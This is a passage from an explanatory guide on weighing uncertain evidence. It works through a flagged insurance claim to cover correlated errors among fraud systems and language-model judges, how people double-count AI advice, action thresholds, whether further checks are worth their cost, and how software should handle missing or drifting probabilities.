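Suppose the insurer runs a second fraud system with the same 80% and 5% rates, and it flags the claim too. If the two systems were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 16 × 16 = 256, and the probability of staging would rise from 24.6% to 83.9%. But both systems use the same policy record and garage invoices, so if one wrongly flags a genuine claim, the other is likely to flag it too.

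The handler needs to know how the second system behaves on claims that the first has already flagged. Suppose it flags 95% of the staged ones and 85% of the genuine ones. If it also flags this claim, the likelihood ratio is only 95/85, or 1.12, and the probability that the claim is staged rises from 24.6% to 26.7%. A failure to flag it would be more informative, with a ratio of 5/15, and would lower the probability to 9.8%.

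Language models can share errors even without sharing a supplier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. For n judges with average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

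n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

This formula describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated but doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40), so getting a second opinion from another company's model doesn't ensure that it is independent.

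Similar results come from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of questions and 42% on another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities and tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

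People also double-count evidence that they share with a machine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, seeing its output didn't improve their diagnoses, but seeing patients' clinical histories, which the AI didn't have, did. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on the same X-ray.

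Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that an AI's help can become harmful when people ignore the overlap between its information and their own, but not from giving it too little weight alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that extra information never harms an ideal reader's decisions but can harm those of someone who treats overlapping signals as independent. A handler who was already suspicious because the policy was so new should therefore ask what evidence the software had that she didn't. If it had none, the flag should add little to her suspicion.

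### Which actions the probability justifies

The action threshold, F/(F + M), is usually lower for an action that can be undone, because acting wrongly (F) costs less.

Let one unit be the loss from paying a staged claim. A wrongful denial causes a loss of 20 units, so the insurer should deny a claim only if the probability that it is staged is above 95.2%. Suppose that holding payment for two weeks causes a genuine customer a loss of 0.1 units and always gives the insurer enough time to expose a staged claim. The threshold for a hold is then 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. At a probability of 24.6%, the insurer should hold the payment but not deny the claim.

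A reversible action may never actually be reversed. If 5% of genuine customers give up when their payment stops and never get their money, the average cost of a wrongful hold rises to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 units. The threshold for holding a payment then rises to about 52%, so a 24.6% probability no longer justifies the hold. An insurer can keep the threshold low by releasing held payments automatically on a fixed date unless somebody finds more evidence.

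A decision maker should account for the seriousness of an accusation in the threshold for acting on it, not in the estimate of whether it is true. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants' judgments differed most from the AI's when it was very confident that someone was deceptive. The average difference was 39.5 points with a less accurate AI and 26.4 with a more accurate one, compared with 22.6 and 15.1 when the AI was very confident that someone was truthful. Reluctance to accuse is reasonable, but a handler who lowers a well-tested 97% to 80% because fraud is a serious charge counts that seriousness twice if the 95.2% threshold already reflects it.

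### When another check is worth paying for

More evidence is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the reader does, and if the expected saving is greater than the cost. Suppose one unit is $10,000, and the insurer can choose between two checks:

- An inspection of the van costs $1,000. It finds apparent proof of staging in 60% of staged claims and 0.5% of genuine ones.
- An interview with the driver costs $100. It raises suspicion in 60% of staged claims and 10% of genuine ones.

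A positive inspection raises the probability of staging from 24.6% to 97.5%, which is enough to deny the claim. A suspicious interview raises it only to 66%, so the insurer would still pay. The table compares three policies for the 650 flagged claims, leaving out the cost of delay.

| Policy | Staged claims paid | Genuine claims denied | Cost of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 160 | 0 | $0 | $1.60 million |
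| Inspect every van | 64 | 2.5 | $650,000 | $1.78 million |
| Interview every driver, inspect only after a suspicious interview | 102 | 0.2 | $210,000 | $1.28 million |

Inspecting every van costs more than it saves, and would be worthwhile only if an inspection cost less than about $720. Interviews alone would waste $65,000, because no result could change a decision. Using both is worthwhile because the interviews identify 145 claims on which an inspection is worth about $3,600. The example assumes that errors in interviews and inspections are independent. The saving would be smaller if the same nervous customers failed both.

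A decision maker should consider the delay a check would cause as well as its price. An extra three weeks may matter little to a customer with spoiled food but leave a self-employed driver without income.

### Passing on the doubt

The last step is to write down enough for the next reader to repeat the earlier ones. For the flagged claim, the record might read:

> The probability that the incident was staged is about 25% (15–38%), given a local base rate of 2%. The evidence is the policy start date and the garage invoices. The second system used the same records, so its flag adds little. Nobody has inspected the van. Payment is on hold for 14 days and will then be released unless the interview or an inspection produces more evidence of staging.

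The record names the evidence, so a later investigator can tell whether a new report adds anything. It also gives the base rate, so another insurer can replace it with its own. The probability and its range should be in the same sentence as the word "staging", because summaries tend to lose qualifications. The insurer should add the outcome when the case closes, to learn whether 80% and 5% are still right.

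### A confident narrative without a tested figure

Many reports give no probability, or give one that nobody has tested. The reader should treat the explanation in such a report as a hypothesis, list other possible explanations, and look for evidence that would distinguish between them.

To weigh the narrative in which the van driver suffered a medical episode, the fleet manager can start with the causes of similar crashes in her own records rather than how convincing the story sounds. Suppose a driver-assistance fault caused 10% of them. She would learn very little from another unanswered call, because an injured driver would be silent whatever caused the crash. She would learn more from the driver-assistance log, which records whether the software applied the brakes. Suppose the software brakes in 95% of crashes caused by a fault and in 10% of other crashes, when it responds correctly to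 an obstacle. If the log shows braking, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 51%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.6%, below her 3.2% threshold for an inspection. She should therefore get the log first if it costs less than inspecting the van.

Considering more rival causes takes time and doesn't always improve the diagnosis. In a test on ten computer failures, Bi and colleagues' system scored 63.6 for its diagnoses when it considered two candidate causes and 53.2 when it considered four, and the average investigation grew from about 7 minutes to 20. Ten cases are too few to establish the best number of candidates. It is reasonable for a report to include any rival cause that would change the decision and to list "something else" as an explicit possibility.

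If there is no time to check anything, the reader can act on the base rate. For medical episodes that rate is 30%, far above the dispatcher's threshold.

### Rules for software that acts on reports

Some reports go to software that pays claims, blocks transactions or dispatches help. Such software shouldn't have to work out from a paragraph whether "signs of a staged crash" means 25% or 95%. It needs separate fields, such as these for the flagged claim:

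| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Assessed |
| Observation and source | Policy began 21 days before the crash (policy record) |
| Leading interpretation | Genuine accident |
| Probability of staging, with range | 25% (15–38%) |
| Base rate used | 2%, local crash claims |
| Rivals | Staged crash; something else |
| Missing evidence | Van inspection |
| Next check | Interview the driver |
| Software version and test record | Version number, with a link to the test on closed claims |

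The system built by Bi and colleagues already exports much of this, but fields written by a language model need checking too. Rafe and Das warn that a model asked for structured output can invent values, omit fields or answer a different question. Software that receives the report should reject values outside a fixed list and probabilities that don't sum to 1.

It also needs a rule for a missing probability. If it reads a blank as 0%, it will pay every unassessed claim without a check, and if it reads a blank as 100%, it will deny them all. A safer rule depends on the action:

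- Before an action that is hard to undo, such as denying a claim, the software should require a tested probability and otherwise send the case to a person.
- For urgent help, it should fall back on the base rate, which is enough to send an ambulance to the van.
- For routine payments, it can also use the base rate, but it should mark the case "not assessed" so that nobody later mistakes it for one that passed a check.

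A missing figure can itself be evidence. COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can abstain, did so for 8% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it, so a withheld prediction cut the odds of sepsis by more than half. Another system might abstain more often on the dangerous cases, so its operator has to measure this before assuming that cases without a prediction carry the base-rate risk.

People can also misread a missing prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working without AI, with all of its predictions, and with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment withheld every wrong prediction, which no real system could do,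 so abstention would probably work less well in practice. When software passes an unassessed case to a person, it should state that it made no assessment and name the next check.

Software can apply a threshold to a probability more consistently than a tired analyst can. In the network-alert simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir, one classifier missed 27,400 attacks with a 50% threshold and 77 with recalibrated probabilities and a 9.1% threshold, but false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. If the range around a probability includes the threshold, as a range of 90–98% does for denying a claim, the software should send the case to a person.

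A threshold can also go out of date without an error message. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank that sends a customer's message to staff whenever its software is less than 90% confident. If an outage raises complaints from one message in ten to four in ten, the same threshold may no longer send the intended share of messages to staff.

Software shouldn't correct itself automatically in such cases, because the same rise in flagged claims can have different causes. Suppose the share of claims that the insurer's software flags doubles from its usual 6.5% to 13%. If staged crashes have become more common, they now make up about 11% of claims, and a flagged claim has a 66% chance of being staged. If a new claim form has caused more false alarms instead, the chance has fallen to 12%. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats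 a changed base rate as one possible cause of poor calibration, to be tested against the data. The insurer's software should stop using the old probability and send flagged claims to people until investigators have checked a random sample of them.
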